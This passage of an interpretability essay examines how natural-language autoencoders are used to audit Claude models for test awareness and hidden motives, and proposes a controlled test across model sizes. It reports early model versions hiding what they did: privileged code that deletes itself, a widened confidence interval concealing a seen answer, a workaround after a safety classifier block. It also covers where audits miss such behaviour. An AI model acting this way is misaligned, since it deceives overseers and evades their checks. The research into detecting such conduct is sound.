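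Just after "491", one explanation described the assistant as attempting to give "a subtly wrong answer" in a manipulative response. An auditor who read only that explanation, without the graph, would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the assistant had lied deliberately.

The two published accounts of this case differ on what each tool contributed. According to the system card, researchers suspected deception because of SAE features and found the innocent explanation using the attribution graph. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the innocent explanation as suggested by the NLA and confirmed by the graph. Both accounts may be right, but if the researchers already knew the graph's result when they read the NLA's explanations, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

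Šekrst and Geld point out that this kind of graph describes a substitute network trained to imitate the original, so it explains the original only if the imitation is faithful. One could test the graph's explanation directly by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in Opus 4.6 and checking whether the model then reports 492.

### Looking for repeated claims

Because NLAs get many details wrong, Anthropic's auditors read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this rule some support. When they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true, but all of those claims were about the text. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic applies the rule to the model's internal state and treats consistent mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the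 model represents it.

Repeated mentions of a theme are stronger evidence when they are more independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true theme appears in 60% of explanations and a false one in 10%. One mention then multiplies the odds that the theme is true by 6, and three independent mentions multiply them by 6³, or 216. But explanations at neighbouring tokens come from the same verbalizer and from similar activations. If the cause of the first mention also guarantees the next two, the factor is still 6. For example, a verbalizer that tended to guess "safety test" whenever a scenario looked dramatic would repeat that guess across tokens.

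### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". They can count the responses in which a model mentions being tested, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA for Opus 4.6 to look for such cases.

They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

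The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of these 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work, which the researchers took as an approximate noise floor. Both were about designing evaluations. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

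Because one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, even a small grader error rate can produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged a random 3% of explanations, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts. The low rates in ordinary use show that the grader wrongly flags far fewer than 3% of explanations there. False alarms could still be more common on benchmark questions, where an explanation may describe an exam format without implying that anyone is testing the model. The noise floor is also uncertain, because 2 out of 50 has a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. A rate of 6% on an evaluation is therefore not clearly above the noise floor, but the rate on SWE-bench Verified is.

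### What moves the measure

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed under three manipulations that should change this belief. One of these was the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use.

Another was steering. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from those on a similar prompt saying that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the resulting vector to the model's activations raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

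They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure was equal or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use, but they object that it needn't be a belief about being tested. A state that encoded benchmark formatting, or the artificial tone of a prompt, would respond to the manipulations in the same way. Some of the flagged explanations fit this objection well. One from SWE-bench Verified contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model could recognise that format without representing that anyone is testing it.

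Steering doesn't settle the matter either. Adding the vector puts the idea of a test into the activations, so it shows only that the NLA can report that idea when it is present. Subtracting the vector is more informative, because the measure could fall only if the activations already contained something along that direction, but that could be artificiality. Material whose format doesn't match its purpose would help, such as old exam questions from students who want help, and tests built from realistic conversations. A measure of belief should track the purpose, at least where the model can infer it.

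Two findings in the Opus 4.6 system card give the belief interpretation some indirect support. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising it, choosing correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. This second finding shows what the model can work out when asked, but doesn't show what it represents during a test.

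The other finding is that Opus 4.6 cooperated somewhat more with misuse when Anthropic subtracted a testing vector during automated audits, whereas random vectors had much smaller effects. In three further tests, including one for blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic also offers a more innocent interpretation, that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test.

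### The blackmail test

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Researchers check whether it threatens to expose him. On this test, fewer transcripts showed awareness in the NLA's output than in the model's own words.

This miss should count for more than one failure in 16, because the blackmail test was the only evaluation where, in more than 5% of transcripts, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested. It was therefore the only one with many known cases of awareness that the NLA could miss.

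Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the sampling. The responses contain thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test takes up only a small part of them. If a response has 5,000 tokens and the remark has 50, the chance that 50 random tokens include any part of it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But sampling can't fully account for the result, because the explanations didn't express awareness even at tokens right next to the remark. The information may have been weak there or represented at another layer, or the verbalizer may have used its limited space for other content. The researchers leave the question open. They advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

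The model had stated its suspicion, which is how the researchers discovered that the explanations had missed it. If the model hadn't stated it, the same explanations would have counted as evidence that it suspected nothing. Comparing the reconstruction error near these statements with the error elsewhere would show whether the error could have alerted the researchers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

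In its description of the methods used on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives no reconstruction score for either the SAE or the verbalizer. It does warn that the verbalizer may confabulate. It also measured evaluation awareness differently from the Opus 4.6 study:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Activations explained | 50 random response tokens per transcript | The colon that opens each of the model's turns |
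| Unit counted | Transcripts | Turns |
| Material | 16 evaluations | Automated audits, without scenarios that mention testing |
| Awareness found | Over 5% of transcripts on 10 evaluations | 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken |
| Ordinary coding work | 2 of 50 transcripts | 7 of about 2,700 turns |

Because of these differences, the figures can't show whether the more capable model was more aware of tests, or whether the NLA had become better or worse at detecting awareness.

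Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer-based judgements. The system card illustrates unspoken awareness with four transcripts that both methods flagged. This agreement makes each example more credible, but the examples don't show how often either method is right.

In the card's most striking cases, early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with extra privileges and then delete itself. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and SAE features for strategic manipulation were active. In another case, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look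 up. It submitted the answer with a widened confidence interval, and the explanations described an effort to avoid suspicion.

It is unclear how much the tools added. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that the confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader of the transcript could already see the deception. The model also called its plan to get round the file permissions "sneaky", and a reader might well have guessed why the code deleted itself. A transcript-only baseline like the one in CHIVE would show whether the explanations helped.

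In another episode, the two tools gave seemingly conflicting results. A safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting in a script, and the model planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. SAE features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests the results are compatible because the features track the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. That may be correct, but without independent evidence an auditor could equally conclude that one of the tools was wrong.

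Anthropic has continued to use these methods on newer models. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers applied NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports interpretability evidence that the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Both findings concern content absent from the transcript, so they are potentially valuable but hard to check.

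### What an audit cannot show

Researchers mostly publish case studies that succeeded, and these don't show how many explanations didn't help, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. In the auditing game with a planted motive, researchers can measure the success rate. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. Even with the NLA, at least 85% of attempts failed. Outside a game, nobody would know that those attempts had failed, because the audit report would be the same if the model had no hidden motive.

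The computation and human work these methods require also limit what auditors examine. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, so auditors must choose which sections to examine. An attribution graph adds considerable human work for each prompt. If auditors spend that effort mainly on alarming explanations, they will rarely check explanations that are falsely reassuring.

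Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are missing where auditors need them most. Researchers could confirm the cause of the language switching by searching the training data, but they have no comparable record of a model's beliefs or of a hidden goal that nobody planted. This objection is serious but slightly too strong, because auditors have a partial record when a model writes that it suspects a test. They could use many such transcripts to estimate how often an NLA misses the suspicion. That estimate might be too low for models that don't state their suspicion, since a stated suspicion may also be easier to find in the activations.

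## How to test for unnoticed failure across model sizes

Audits rarely come with known answers, so they can't show whether explanations become less reliable as models grow. A controlled test needs known answers at every model size and must measure reconstruction, plausibility and reliability for the same tools. No published study appears to have done all of this. The test proposed here combines methods that researchers have so far used separately.

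### The nearest existing comparison

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran the same evaluation on four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model checked each claim in an explanation against the source text. It also read the explanation alone and tried to identify properties of the text, such as its topic, and to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

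| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text | Properties of the text identified | Score for predicting the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 83.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 65.1 |

Explanations for the larger models contained no more unsupported claims than those for the smaller ones. Only the two Gemma models belong to the same family, and the larger of them did slightly better on all three measures. The low score for predicting Llama's responses looks more like unnoticed failure on a larger model, but it is hard to interpret because each target generated its own responses, so the mix of answers and refusals may have differed, and no predictor did the same task from the transcript. Lek and colleagues give FVE for the released NLAs only as a range, 0.75 to 0.80,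 which doesn't show how it varied with size.

They retrained two of these NLAs, and the results are another reason for caution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the retrained NLA made unsupported claims 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the released one. This 9-point difference between two tools for the same model is larger than the 7-point difference between the two Gemma models.

### The procedure

1. Choose at least three sizes of one model family, such as the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.
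2. Train an NLA for each size with the same texts, warm-start summaries and length limit, at the same relative depth. Repeat the training from at least three random starts.
3. Measure FVE on the same texts and tokens at every size, with all activations rescaled to length 1. Measure it again on the prompts used in the behavioural check.
4. Ask raters to score how believable each explanation is, from 1 to 5, without showing them the source text or telling them the model's size.
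5. Collect held-out cases of each target's behaviour. One predictor, the same for every size, judges each case from the transcript alone and then, in a fresh session, from the transcript and the tool's output.
6. Run the controls described below at every size.
7. Publish the decision rule before looking at any results for the largest model.

Testing models at the same relative depth is a reasonable default, but it can produce a false alarm. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked activation oracles to name a secret word that the target model had learned but never wrote. For Qwen3-8B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from halfway through the model. For Qwen3.6-27B, in a comparison of layers, it was right 6% of the time at the halfway point and 41% at three-quarters of the depth. Testing both models only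 at the halfway point would have led to the conclusion that the oracle fails on the larger one. Testers can avoid this error by training at several depths, choosing one on separate development cases, and also reporting the result for the fixed depth.

The rating procedure also has to stay the same across model sizes. For Pythia-160M, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that switching from a general text collection to code lowered one average automated score for feature labels from 0.71 to 0.57 and raised another from 0.66 to 0.69. A team that changed its texts or its judge between sizes could mistake such a shift for an effect of size.

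With five or more sizes, researchers could also make a forecast. Madsen and colleagues fitted curves of the form

m(P, D) = e ± (A·P^−α + B·D^−β)

to interpretability measures m of small models with P parameters and D training tokens. They then compared the extrapolated values with those of their 8-billion-parameter model. Three of four measures fell within the error bounds, and the other was better than predicted. Their models were built to be interpretable, so the curves themselves needn't apply elsewhere, but a published forecast for the largest model would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

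### What the controls rule out

The transcript-only baseline prevents a tool from getting credit for what any reader of the transcript could see. One version of this baseline should also give the predictor the target model's own explanation of its behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) show why in *Pando*, where they trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to follow hidden decision rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false rule, and some to give no explanation. A predictor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

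With truthful models, the predictor's accuracy was 73.0% from the decisions alone, 79.4% with the best interpretability tool and 81.8% with the model's own explanation. So the tool appeared useful, even though asking the model to explain itself worked better. If larger models explain themselves more truthfully, a test that doesn't include the model's own explanation as a baseline could fail to show that the tool has become unnecessary.

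Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on uplift for the best possible predictor:

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the behaviour once the predictor has everything else. An uplift of 8 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.08², or 0.0128 nats. Real predictors are imperfect, so they can gain even when I is zero, because the tool's text points them to something they overlooked in the transcript. A second, stronger predictor helps to detect this.

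**Shuffled tool outputs.** In this control, the predictor receives an explanation that belongs to a different transcript. If it does just as well as with the right one, the gain came from something other than the activation, such as a longer prompt or general knowledge in the verbalizer's weights. A random explanation is easy to recognise as irrelevant, however, so Lek and colleagues use a stricter version. They pair closely related texts that differ in the answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compare

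ln(p_matched / p_swapped),

where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer. This measure can exaggerate a tool's usefulness. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 without any explanation, 0.75 with the right one and 0.30 with the swapped one. The total is 0.92 nats, but only ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, is a gain from the right explanation. The other 0.69 measures how badly the wrong one misled the judge. A comparison across sizes should report the two parts separately.

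**A target with random weights.** SAEs can get good label scores on a model that has learned nothing, so researchers should also test an NLA on a model with random weights to check how much of its score comes from words that simply pass through the network. Because the verbalizer has to write English, it would start as a copy of the trained model and learn to read the random model's activations. A random model has no sensible behaviour to predict, so this control applies to FVE and claim accuracy but not to uplift.

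Testing with a reconstructor that wasn't trained on the verbalizer's output can reveal a private code, meaning wording that only the verbalizer and its original reconstructor understand. If replacing the original reconstructor lowers FVE much more for large targets than for small ones, the large targets' FVE depends more on such wording. Researchers would also need to repeat Dingeto's sensitivity check for every target, because the sensitivity of the test that changes single claims may vary with target size.

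A test across model sizes would also need to compare false accounts with ordinary word swaps that change the text to the same extent. Otherwise, a reconstructor that had only become more sensitive to wording could seem to have become more sensitive to truth. When Denamganaï matched each fluent false account with a mechanical edit in this way, the AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher for the false accounts, with p-values between 0.048 and 0.096.

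### Planted facts and how to ask about them

The predictor's test depends on behaviours that occur naturally, and these differ between models. Planting the same fact in every size gives researchers a question with the same known answer throughout. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 secret words for each target and tested the oracles both with free answers and by scoring the 20 words as options:

| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
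|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracle answered in free text, accuracy fell with model size for Qwen and doubled for Gemma. When it had to choose from a list, the larger Gemma model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were often generic words like "secret", so the free-text score partly reflects how an oracle phrases its answers. A study across sizes should therefore test with a list as well, but keep free text, because an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no list to choose from.

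These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models are from later generations and different groups planted the words in the smaller and larger targets. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the method of planting matters a lot. The best layer for steering also varied with the planted behaviour. Middle layers worked better for a behaviour about Italian food, and later layers worked better for one about military submarines.

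A fair comparison would therefore plant several unrelated facts, mix the planting data with ordinary conversations, and confirm that models of each size act on each fact about equally often. It would also run the tool on an unaltered copy of the target, to check that the tool isn't repeating something in its own weights.

### A decision rule

The researchers have to decide beforehand how far a score must drop to count as a fall. Reasonable margins might be 0.02 for FVE, 0.2 on the five-point plausibility scale and 4 percentage points for uplift. These are judgement calls, and a team with a different use in mind could justify different margins.

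| Verdict on unnoticed failure | FVE and plausibility | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed for this tool and family | Intervals rule out a fall larger than the margin | Clearly positive for the smallest model and at least 4 points lower for the largest, with a 95% interval for the fall that excludes zero |
| Refuted over this range of sizes | Intervals rule out a fall larger than the margin | Clearly positive for the smallest model, with a 95% interval for the fall that lies entirely below 4 points |
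| Refuted, because the failure is visible | At least one clearly falls by more than its margin | Falls |
| Open | Any other result | No uplift for the smallest model, an interval too wide to decide, or a control that fails |

The requirement of positive uplift for the smallest model matters because a tool that starts with no uplift, like those Karvonen and colleagues tested with CHIVE, has none to lose on larger models.

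### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 800 claims about a small model and 800 about a large one, and the two sets of claims are equally plausible.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy from the transcript alone | 70% | 78% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 78% | 78% |
| Uplift | 8 points | 0 points |

A developer who looked only at FVE would see a slight improvement, but the uplift has fallen by 8 points. If all four accuracies are treated as independent, the standard error of this fall is

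√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.78 × 0.22) / 800] ≈ 0.030,

or 3 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3, or roughly 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero.

The large model's baseline is higher, so the tool has fewer errors to correct. It removes 8 of the small model's 30 points of error, or 27%. If it also removed 27% of the large model's 22 points, the uplift would be about 6 points. Less room for improvement would therefore explain only about 2 points of the 8-point fall in uplift. The difference between the shares of error removed, 27% and 0%, has a 95% interval of about 4 to 49 points, so it also excludes zero, though narrowly.

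This rules out a ceiling at 100%, but the true ceiling may be lower. Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on their claims, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. If 78% were the highest achievable accuracy on the large model's claims, even a perfect explanation couldn't raise it. One way to check is to give the predictor the measured results of other edits to the same prompt. If its accuracy rises to 85%, the tool's explanations fell short of what was achievable. If it stays at 78%, we still don't know whether 78% is the ceiling.

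The standard error of 3 points is also only a starting point. The predictor judges the same claims with and without the tool, so what matters is how many answers change. Say the tool corrects 12% of the small model's claims and spoils 4%, and corrects and spoils 6% each for the large model. The standard error of the fall is then

√[(0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08²)/800 + (0.06 + 0.06)/800] ≈ 0.018,

and the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points.

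The interval widens further when several claims come from the same investigation. CHIVE takes up to four claims from each, and one mistake about the behaviour may make all four of the predictor's answers wrong. With four claims per investigation and a correlation of 0.2 between their scores, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large, and the interval becomes roughly 3 to 13 points. Tests that use planted facts have the same problem. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 samples per oracle, but from only 20 secret words, and accuracy varied about tenfold between words.

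Differences between training runs could matter even more. If retraining the same NLA typically moved its uplift by 3 points, comparing two sizes with one run each would add a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4 points. This error would shrink with more training runs per size but not with more claims.

In this example, refuting the hypothesis takes more data than confirming it. Even if the measured fall were zero, the interval for related claims would be about ±4.6 points, too wide to exclude a fall of 4 points. To exclude it, the researchers would need around 1,050 claims per model size, and more to allow for differences between training runs.

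### When test items stop working

The main difficulty is that the test can weaken as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing asked about a writer's native language or a book's period. These questions work as a test because Qwen3-8B can't answer them reliably from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 can answer them far more accurately, so if the target were as capable as Opus, an NLA would have little to add, however good its explanations were.

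Bazzani and Mossing expect the test items to work only for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. For stronger models, they suggest choosing new attributes that help predict text but that the model can't report. This keeps the test usable, but it then uses different questions for the weaker and stronger models, and the new attributes may be harder to read from activations.

Tests with misleading hints have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues wanted multiple-choice questions that a model gets wrong because of a hint, along with questions that it gets wrong anyway. Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong, so they let hints point to correct answers as well. As a result, an answer that the hint hadn't influenced was more likely to be correct, and a strong predictor could do well partly by solving the question.

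Natural behaviours also become scarcer in larger models. From transcripts of automated audits, CHIVE produced 1,196 usable claims about Qwen3-8B but only 580 about Qwen3.5-397B. The baseline doesn't always rise with size. In one test, users gave their own opinion on a moral conflict, and Opus 4.8 tried to identify the answers that this opinion had changed. It identified 67% of them for Qwen3-8B and 32% for the larger model, while its false alarm rate fell from 12% to 3%.

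Pando shows that accuracy can also understate a tool's contribution when the task is hard. The best tool added about 2 points of accuracy when the hidden rule depended on one property of the input, 6.5 points with two properties and less than 4 with four. Yet its advantage in identifying which properties mattered, scored separately, kept growing, from 6 to 23 points. The tool helped the predictor identify the relevant properties of complex rules, but the predictor still couldn't work out the exact thresholds. If larger models behave in more complicated ways, uplift could fall for this reason alone, so researchers should also score whether the predictor identifies the right cause.

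One response is to use only items that work at every size. This makes the comparison fair but leaves a shrinking and unusual set of cases. Another is to build new items for each size and match them by type and difficulty. Suppose a tool adds 10 points on coding mistakes and 2 points on oddities in stories, on either model. If three-quarters of the small model's claims are about code but only a quarter of the large model's are, the tool adds an average of 8 points for the small model and 4 for the large one. Giving both types equal weight at both sizes yields 6 points for each model, so the apparent fall disappears.

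When researchers match claims by difficulty, they may select ones that the predictor got wrong. Some of those errors will have been unlucky guesses, so accuracy will improve on a second attempt even without the tool. Researchers should therefore use one set of predictions to select the claims and a separate set to calculate the baseline.

Planted facts avoid most of these problems, but they may be easier to detect than anything a model learns in ordinary training. A fall in uplift would be most convincing if it appeared with all three of shared items, matched items and planted facts. If it appeared only with items built separately for each size, the items would be the more likely cause.

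### Predictors and training budgets

The predictor should be a different model from the target, and its version should stay fixed throughout the study. A very strong predictor leaves little room for uplift, while a weak one may be misled by fluent text or helped by a restatement of the transcript. The researchers should name one predictor for the main result in advance and also report results from a weaker and a stronger one. If the fall appears with only one predictor, it might reflect how that predictor handles the text rather than the quality of the explanations.

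Any choice of training budget can bias the comparison between model sizes. Training for equal numbers of steps may leave the larger model's NLA undertrained, but training it until its FVE matches the smaller model's could make its explanations less reliable. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Scores on some of Bazzani and Mossing's checks also fell with long training. By contrast, the related tool in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* generally performed better as the number of training questions rose from 200,000 to 951,000.

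Researchers could avoid choosing a single training budget by saving each NLA at many points during training and plotting uplift against both FVE and the number of steps. If the larger model's curve lay below the smaller one's throughout, unequal budgets would be unlikely to explain the difference. If the curves crossed, the result would depend on when training stopped and wouldn't settle the question.

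### Finding the cause of a fall

If uplift falls, a linear probe can help locate the problem. The NLA is at fault if a probe can still decode the relevant content from the large model's activations but the NLA's explanations no longer include it. If a good probe also fails, the content may be stored elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

Training a new probe for the larger model requires labelled examples, but researchers may be able to transfer the smaller model's probe instead. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used linear maps to transfer probes and steering directions across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction acts on to the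 fitting data raised this to 102%. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the map was fitted on the wrong texts.

Changing the training objective would test whether the reconstruction objective causes the failure. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. This can reward details that an ordinary reconstructor doesn't use because they don't change its single best prediction. On three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful as ordinary ones, and unsupported claims increased much less during training. If uplift fell with model size for ordinary NLAs but not for Flow-NLAs, the reconstruction objective would be the most likely cause.

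### Cost

The behavioural cases are fairly cheap to produce. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2, and one evaluation run about $3,300. The run for Gemma-3-27B yielded 1,294 usable claims, so 800 claims would cost roughly $2,000 per model size. These figures cover the calls to Claude Opus but not the cost of running the target or the predictor. A cheaper investigator could cut the cost of those calls by more than 90%, and the labels would still be valid because they come from measured behaviour.

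Training the tools takes more compute, and the amount rises with model size. For activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on a newer processor for Llama-3.3-70B. NLAs need more. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours, so three runs would take about 1,700, not counting any tests of other depths or objectives. A team with limited compute could start with Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, for which Anthropic has already released NLAs, and first check whether the smaller model's tool gives any uplift.
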